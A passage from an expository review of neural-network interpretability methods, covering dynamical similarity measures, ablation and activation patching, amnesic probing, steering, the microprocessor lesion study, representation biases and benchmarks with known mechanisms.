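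Activity can also differ in shape between networks that solve a task in the same way. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, with 30 random starts for each.

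They compared the shape of the activity using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of each network's units that correlate as strongly as possible. On every task, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In one comparison, trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with a different activation function, although only the trained networks could do the task.

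The researchers then compared the networks' fixed points. For a task that required remembering three signals, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points, with links showing how often activity near one moved to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The agreement was weaker on a task that required adding up noisy evidence, where the arrangement of fixed points differed by activation function. LSTMs and similar architectures also spread the running total over more dimensions than simple recurrent networks did.

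The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the exceptions, which made up less than 10% of the networks on the memory task. Discarding them probably made the networks look somewhat more uniform.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare how activity evolves without having to find fixed points. For each system, the method joins the current activity to several earlier snapshots to make one long vector, and then reduces the vector's dimensions. Call the result *z*ₜ. The method next fits a matrix *A* that predicts each vector from the previous one:

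*z*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *A* *z*ₜ

Like the matrices that Kayal and Dashti fitted to transformer layers, *A* approximates a nonlinear system with a linear rule. Finally, DSA rotates or reflects one system's coordinates to bring the two rules as close together as possible:

*d* = min_C ‖*A*₁ − *C* *A*₂ *C*⁻¹‖

Here *C* is any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, suppose one system's activity shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and another's shrinks to 0.5. Both move along a straight line to zero, so their paths have the same shape, but the distance between their rules is 0.4.

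Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks that had learned the three-signal memory task. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, while DSA showed almost no difference between them, consistent with the fixed-point results. They then tested three types of decision-making network whose inputs had been tuned to make their average activity look the same. DSA distinguished the types almost perfectly using the noise in individual trials. When the researchers bent a ring attractor into different shapes, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. The distance between a line attractor and a complete ring was almost π/2.

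These results are impressive, but the networks were small and the researchers already knew which ones should match. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show that the method can miss true matches and report false ones. They count two systems as performing the same computation if relabelling the states of one turns its update rule into the other's. Some relabellings stretch the space of states unevenly, which no rotation can do, so DSA may report a large distance between equivalent systems. It may also report a small distance between systems that differ, because a rotation can align them even though no relabelling of states would.

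Godara and colleagues propose considering only alignments that correspond to a relabelling. They tested this on ten versions of a simple equation whose behaviour ranges from settling at a fixed point to chaos. After they distorted the states of one copy of each version, their method identified the equivalent systems, but DSA did not. However, they gave their method a family of possible relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody has such a family for two trained networks, and choosing a poor one could make the method miss a real match.

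DSA also ignores inputs, as Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out. This is a serious problem for agents, because two agents with the same internal dynamics will receive different observations if they take different routes. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs and compares each.

None of these measures has a threshold above which two networks count as computing in the same way. Researchers can make a score easier to interpret by also reporting scores for pairs whose relationship they know, such as two training runs of the same network, or a trained and an untrained network given the same inputs.

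## Removing or changing activity to test what it does

Decoders and similarity scores describe a network's activity without disturbing it. Neuroscientists also test what a brain region does by damaging it, temporarily silencing it or stimulating it, and observing how the animal's behaviour changes. In an artificial network, a researcher can do the same to any unit at any time step and then restore the original network exactly. Lindsay points out that neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling result to input from a region they didn't record, but that this excuse isn't available for an artificial network because all of it can be recorded.

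### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation usually means setting a unit to zero or to its average activation. For example, a unit's activation might be 8 when a wall is ahead of an agent and 10 when the way is clear. Setting the unit to zero gives the next layer a value it has never received from that unit, so the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to walls. The average, 9, is closer to normal but matches neither situation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose, because zero and the average can disturb a network by very different amounts.

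A third option is to copy in the unit's value from another run, which is called activation patching. Copying in an 8 when the way is clear tests a specific prediction, that the agent will act as if there were a wall. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from language models. One component's activity is saved while the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then copied into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The memory transplant between blind navigation agents was activation patching applied to the whole network state.

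### Removing selective units

A unit that responds mainly to cats seems likely to be important for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on image-recognition networks. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

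In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Depth may explain part of this, because later layers had more selective units and were less sensitive to ablation. But the negative relationship also appeared within early layers, and there was no relationship within later layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs also did not depend more on selective units than on others.

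Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole categories, so a unit that detects a feature such as fur might matter more than its score suggests. Removing units one at a time also underestimates the importance of any unit that has a near-duplicate. The navigation network is a similar case, because its grid-like units had striking tuning but it could track its position without them.

The researchers set units to zero because setting them to their average activity did more damage. The averages may have done more damage because these units output zero whenever their input is negative, which makes zero a common value.

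### Erasing a decoded direction

If a decoder has found a variable along a direction *w*, a researcher can remove that direction from the network state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − *w*(*w* · *h*)/(*w* · *w*)

For example, if *w* = (1, 2) and *h* = (4, 3), then *w* · *h* = 10 and *w* · *w* = 5. The formula subtracts (10/5) × (1, 2) = (2, 4) from *h*, which leaves *h*′ = (2, −1). The result is *w* · *h*′ = 0. The formula gives 0 for every other state too, so this decoder's output is the same for all of them.

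After a projection removes the activity that one decoder uses, a different decoder might still read the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores a variable *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). The projection changes the state to (0, *y*), so a decoder that uses only the first unit fails, but a new decoder can read *y* from the second.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, dealt with this by repeating the projection. They trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%, because in this experiment its input included the word it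 had to predict.

| Property erased | Decoding accuracy before erasure (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
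| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Decoding accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance. However, with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because classifiers could identify them well above the baseline, yet erasing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy at all. BERT may still have used them in earlier layers, since erasing them from middle layers reduced its accuracy somewhat when the researchers hid the word it had to predict.

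The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. The procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

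Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with two more precise methods, which remove only about one direction per label. Erasing the 45 parts of speech lowered word accuracy to 65.4% with one method and 71.0% with the other, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT therefore relied on parts of speech, but far less than the original experiment suggested. When the researchers reran the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties.

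### Tests on newer models

Many studies still remove only one direction. Jiang tested this on small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer type of language model that carries a state from token to token. One task was to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In every case tested, a new decoder recovered the original accuracy after Jiang removed the direction.

Removing a single direction can make a network appear not to use a variable that it does use. For a pretrained Mamba on the odd-or-even task, removing one direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but erasing every direction from which a linear decoder could read the variable destroyed almost all of the model's performance. Across two pretrained models, full erasure reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size. Decoding worked best several layers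 above the layer where ablation did the most damage, so a peak in decoding accuracy is a poor guide to where a network uses a variable.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features, then compared the features most aligned with the probe with those that most affected the model's answers. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number of features used only by the probe changed 6%, and random features 1%.

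### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a direction to the network state instead of removing one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the formula

*h*′ = *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*

where *w* has length 1 and *a* sets the strength relative to the length of the state.

The best direction for decoding a variable may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one unit's activation equals an agent's distance from a wall plus its speed, and another's equals its speed alone. The best decoder for distance subtracts the second unit from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when only the distance changes, the activity moves along (1, 0). Adding the decoder's direction to the activity would also lower the second unit, as if the agent had slowed down. If speed is unrelated to distance, the average activity far from the wall minus the average activity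 near it points along (1, 0), which is the better direction for changing the represented distance.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in averages as the best decoding directions were. A weak response to steering along a decoder's direction is therefore not good evidence that a model ignores the variable.

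The effect also depends on the model's state before steering. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers varied between attempts. It rose by only 2 to 5 points on questions where the models kept giving the same wrong answer.

### States the network never visits

Even values copied from real runs can form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers also found that three common intervention methods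 produced unusual states in real language models.

An unusual state created by changing a network's activity may be harmless. If the next layer's weights map the unusual part of the change to zero, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without that part. But an unusual state can also activate units that are silent on normal inputs, and those units may produce the expected answer in a way the network normally doesn't.

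### Compensation for missing parts

Ablation can also miss a component that the network normally uses, because other components compensate for its loss. A well-known example comes from GPT-2, an early language model. A typical test sentence mentions that Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts that when researchers removed these heads, backup heads became active, and heads that normally make "Mary" a less likely output had less effect.

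Compensation can grow as more components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier information, and the backup response increased as they were removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups by removing the main components and then measuring which others have become more important. The resulting ranking agreed with direct measurements of compensation in 11 of 12 test cases.

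### Success through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that steering and patching can also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has three units and copies its input *x* to its output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Suppose a network represents *x* in three units as (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero in normal runs, so only the third determines the output. The state is (1, 0, 1) when *x* = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when *x* = 5. Patching activity from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) sets the sum of the first two units to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the new state is (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had changed the stored value of *x*. But the patch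 actually used variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

The researchers then looked for this effect in GPT-2, using sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model score the wrong name higher, and measured how much the patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

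| What they patched | Reduction in the gap (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model give the right answer, but replacing one direction within the layer had a large harmful effect. Removing the part of that direction that the layer's output weights map to zero eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

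In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions, and they think the results reflect how networks distribute information. They point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. They calculate that the third unit's direction in the three-unit network keeps only 20% of its effect after the disconnected part is removed.

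That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length restores the full effect. But the same is true of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can swap the directions' roles.

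Patching the MLP direction and patching the whole layer give conflicting results, which is good evidence that the direction's effect is not part of the layer's normal contribution. Wu and colleagues are right that patching the direction rarely changed the answer, but their reply doesn't resolve this conflict.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. When they trained directions to change the gender of a pronoun, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through planted pathways that pushed units outside their normal range. Measuring how unusual the patched state was did not reveal which interventions these were. On this task, patched states tended to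 be closer to normal when an intervention succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded genuinely.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but a check for such units can miss unusual combinations of activations. In tests with a planted pathway, the check caught 80–94% of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway made individual units unusual, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual.

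### What a combined result supports

Suppose a decoder predicts an agent's distance from its starting point in new episodes, and does better than the controls. Suppose also that erasing all linearly decodable information about distance makes the agent turn for home at the wrong time, while erasing random subspaces of the same size does not, and that patching in activity from a run in which the agent was further away makes it turn back sooner. A researcher can then say that, in situations like those tested, this activity carries information about distance and influences when the agent turns for home.

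The patching result is especially valuable because it predicts a specific change in behaviour, whereas many kinds of damage could make an agent turn at the wrong time. Decoding a variable would not be enough to show that the agent uses it, since changing some well-decoded variables in the Sokoban agents barely altered their moves.

To also claim that the agent normally decides this way, the researcher would need evidence that the patch did not work through a dormant pathway. Patching the whole component should have a similar effect, and the effect should persist when later units are held within their normal ranges. If erasure has no effect, the researcher can conclude at most that the agent can manage without linearly decodable information about distance at that layer. Another part of the network may have compensated, or the agent may use the information in a nonlinear form.

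## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Decoding, ablation and patching can all support the same explanation of a network even if it leaves out most of what the network does. Researchers can't tell how much is missing unless they already know how the system works, so some have tried neuroscience methods on machines that people designed, or on networks whose workings they already partly knew.

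The idea began as satire. In 2002 Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined neuroscientists studying a computer. One of them examines a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that the few that can't display video properly all have damaged video cards. The researcher correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but this doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

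### A chip running video games

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

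Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each containing a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead towards a description like this.

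"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with the chip's wiring. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. One type stored information between steps, others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups are meaningful, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

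For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors in this way had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped every game. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The 186 are parts of general-purpose circuits such as adders, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. One game may need an operation before its first frame that the others don't. A transistor with "no effect" may still be useful, because forcing it on changes little if it is usually on anyway.

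To make tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's activity differed between stages of the game.

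The correlations between transistors also resembled those in brains. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, but a model that treated them as independent did badly at predicting how many would switch together. The chip produced this pattern with very simple interactions, so the pattern is weak evidence about the computation behind it, though neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how neurons interact.

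Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity within patches of the chip to imitate local field potentials, the combined electrical signals of many neighbouring neurons. Different patches had different rhythms, and the mix of frequencies resembled that of real brain signals. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation.

They used the same averages to test for Granger causality, that is, whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity beyond what the second region's own past provides. Some results were right, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But the analysis missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and it linked two parts of the decoding circuit that work independently.

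Finally, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of PCA, to describe all the transistors' activity as sums of six shared signals. Some of the signals closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but the clock paces every computation, so finding it doesn't explain any particular one. The researchers had also chosen six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they compared each with 25 known signals, so some good matches are to be expected by chance among the 150 comparisons.

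### Was the chip a fair test?

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with the study's general point. But he said that one group's failure to understand a microprocessor doesn't show what a whole field could do over decades with specialised tools. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a test of the naive use of these methods.

They also acknowledge that a chip is very different from a brain. A small team designed it in a few years, it does much less in parallel, and a neuron typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. They argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has few modules, no randomness and only one type of component, and they could record all of it.

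The games are a more serious weakness because nobody was playing them, and the recordings covered little more than the chip starting up. The researchers suggest that lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they didn't run custom code because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with animals. Researchers who study artificial networks can choose any input, so this part of the failure may not apply to them.

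The study also mostly stopped at the first result from each method. If a transistor seems to control brightness, the obvious next step is to switch it and see whether the brightness changes as predicted. That test would probably have ruled out the misleading tuning curves quickly.

### Judging a method by the experiments it suggests

Lindsay proposes judging methods by this next step. An analysis gets the lowest grade if its results can't be interpreted, and the second lowest if they offer some intuition but suggest no experiment. It gets a higher grade if it suggests a specific experiment, and the highest if the experiment confirms its prediction. Researchers would decide in advance which methods to try on which networks, test many of each, and publish the failures too.

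In Lindsay's example, a network classifies handwritten digits with various kinds of visual noise added. Demixed PCA might separate the activity into some components that depend on the digit and others that depend on the noise. A researcher could then remove the noise components, predicting that the network would classify digits more accurately. That prediction could fail even if the analysis were right, because the noise components might already have no effect on later layers. The method's grade therefore depends partly on how well the researcher designs the experiment.

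Lindsay prefers artificial networks to the microprocessor as a test bed because they are more like brains. Their units add up weighted inputs, as neurons roughly do, and they learn their tasks instead of following a designer's plan. Some methods are still hard to test on them. Researchers who study correlated noise, for example, would have to add the noise themselves.

Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows a trained network's algorithm beforehand. Researchers who know the answer may believe that a method led them to it when they relied largely on what they already knew. They also tend to build test systems with simple mechanisms, and so favour methods that find mechanisms of that kind. Finding an unexpected mechanism that later experiments confirm is a harder test of a method than recovering a known one.

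These are good reasons not to rely only on designed systems. However, experiments on an unfamiliar network can confirm what a method found but may not reveal what it missed, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that their ForageWorld agents are not too complex for neuroscience methods, since brains are at least as complex. They add that if the methods can't explain an agent whose behaviour and activity are fully recorded, the methods will be of limited use for brains.

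This argument is persuasive for general methods such as decoding, but less so for methods that rely on anatomy. For example, averaging over neighbouring cells makes little sense in a network whose units are in arbitrary order. Full access to a network also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In ForageWorld, researchers could decode the agents' future positions, but this didn't show that the agents planned.

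### Simple features hide complex ones

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to perform known computations. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 zeros and ones and was trained to output two unrelated features of them. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

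Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then used each feature's value to predict the activity of the last layer before the output. They measured how strongly the layer represented the feature by the share of variance explained (*R*²). The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, even though the output layer had to read out both features in the same way.

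This can happen if, for example, the easy feature switches the activity between −3 and 3 along one direction, and the hard feature switches it between −1 and 1 along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total, but the sign of the activity along each direction gives the corresponding answer perfectly. Flipping the hard answer would also take a smaller change in activity. When Lampinen and colleagues altered their network's activity, they could flip either answer without affecting the other, and the hard one did need a smaller change.

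Any method that uses variance as a measure of importance will tend to miss the hard feature. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activity formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. With only those two components, the network's output was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard feature rose above chance only with four or more components. Representational similarity analysis was also misleading, because two networks that computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

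The bias has at least two causes. Networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on but not both, or by checking for each input being on without the other. These methods produce different patterns of activity, so the hard feature's variance is spread over several patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap between the easy and hard features disappeared.

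Simple features aren't always represented most strongly. One type of image-recognition network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour first. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier were generally represented more strongly. It can therefore be hard to predict which features a new network will favour.

A decoder trained to find the hard feature would probably succeed, since the network's own output layer does. Methods that search for features without labels, such as PCA and sparse autoencoders, are more likely to miss it. Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to favour strongly represented features because they are trained to reproduce as much of the activity's variance as possible.

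A linear decoder could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network, so decoding it from a trained network would be poor evidence of learning.

Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. In this example, they could find the easy feature, confirm its role by experiment and earn Lindsay's highest grade while missing half of what the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the network's behaviour. Researchers who did this would notice that changing the easy feature never affects the second output, and would keep looking.

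They also point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is encrypted, so the system can compute systematically without leaving anything a simple decoder could read. Such calculations are very slow, and there is little reason to expect training to produce anything similar.

### Models fitted to part of a network

Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network to reproduce recorded brain activity and then study the network in place of the brain. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated circuits, so they could compare the fitted model with the true mechanism.

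They used two circuits that keep a running total of an input. One has a line attractor. The other is a chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself. Both follow the equation

τ d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *Jz* + *bu*

where *z* is the circuit's activity, *J* its internal connections, *u* the input, *b* the input weights and τ the time constant of a single unit. An eigenvalue λ of *J* gives a time constant of τ/|1 − λ| (using the real part if λ is complex). The line attractor has one eigenvalue at 1, while all the chain's eigenvalues are 0.

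The researchers recorded 5% of the units in each circuit and fitted a five-dimensional linear model to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to have a line attractor, although the chain circuit has none. In each model, the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest, and earlier research had treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of a line attractor.

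The error occurs because the fitted model has too few dimensions to hold a signal the way the chain does. A chain can hold a signal for roughly τ times its number of stages. If τ is 10 milliseconds, a chain of 100 stages can hold a signal for about a second, but a five-dimensional model working the same way could hold it for only about 50 milliseconds. To reproduce the longer memory, the fitted model needs an eigenvalue close to 1.

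The same error can occur with just two units. Suppose one unit excites another, neither excites itself, and both receive equal, independent noise. A researcher records only the second unit for a long time and fits a one-unit model. By Qian and colleagues' formula, if the true connection has weight *w*, the unit will appear to excite itself with weight *w*²/(2 + *w*²):

| True connection between the units | Apparent self-excitation | Apparent time constant |
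|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5τ |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3τ |
| 4 | 0.89 | 9τ |

The true time constant is τ in every row. The recorded unit's activity persists because the unrecorded unit keeps driving it, but the model can represent this persistence only as self-excitation.

Partial recording doesn't always mislead. The fitted models didn't gain false attractors when connections were symmetric, as in the classic line attractor, but in nonlinear circuits they could gain stable fixed points and limit cycles that the real circuit lacked. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) adds that when researchers sample neurons extremely sparsely, their reconstruction of the dynamics can be far off even if they know the true equations.

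Researchers can avoid this problem in artificial networks by recording every unit. In the linear case, a model fitted to enough data from all the units recovers the true connections. But the problem returns if researchers treat a sample of units, or a single layer that receives input from elsewhere, as a self-contained system.

### Benchmarks with a known mechanism

A good prediction score was also misleading in the benchmark from *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026), even though its models had access to every unit they had to predict. The benchmark used a simulated larval zebrafish that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. The researchers recorded the 36 units of its visual and movement circuit under four patterns of motion. A search program then used a language model to write and improve hundreds of candidate models of the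 circuit. The researchers trained these models on three of the patterns and tested them on the fourth.

The best model from an unrestricted search predicted new recordings of the three familiar patterns with almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth pattern. The researchers calculated how strongly each unit in the model affected the others and compared this with the real circuit. The model largely lacked the connections from one visual area to the next, and instead contained connections within the second area that the real circuit did not have.

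They then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed, but not their strengths or signs (excitatory or inhibitory). The best model from this search generalised much better than the earlier one and had less than a thirtieth of the error in its connections. Part of this improvement came directly from the diagram, which ruled out the false connections in the earlier model. The search still had to find the signs and relative strengths of the real connections, and it found them correctly.

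The true circuit predicted activity worse than a simple average did when the researchers removed its sensory input. A benchmark that ignored the input would therefore have ranked the correct mechanism below a model with no mechanism.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) ran a similar test with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron produces a spike. It trained models on the current entering a simulated neuron and the resulting voltage. Even recovering the neuron's unrecorded variables was not enough to show that a model had learned the right dynamics.

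For language models, the closest equivalent is a transformer compiled from a program. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the sequence "x a x x" gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The compiled network marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks. An interpretability method should find these two steps. A decoder could also read from the result whether "x" makes up more than half of the tokens so far, although the program never uses that fact.

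Compiled transformers are unrealistically tidy because each variable gets its own direction in the residual stream. A method might work on them and fail on a trained network, where features overlap. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a set of transformers trained with a penalty whenever swapping activations between runs didn't have the same effect as the corresponding swap in a chosen program. These networks have more natural weights than compiled transformers, and their mechanism is still largely known.

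The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025), mostly uses ordinary language models. One of its tests scores how well a method locates a variable the model is thought to use, by checking whether patching that variable changes the answer as predicted. Directions trained for this purpose did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual units. Nobody fully knows these models' mechanisms, so this test is closer to Lindsay's standard than to the microprocessor study. The test also can't rule out that some trained directions succeed through dormant pathways.
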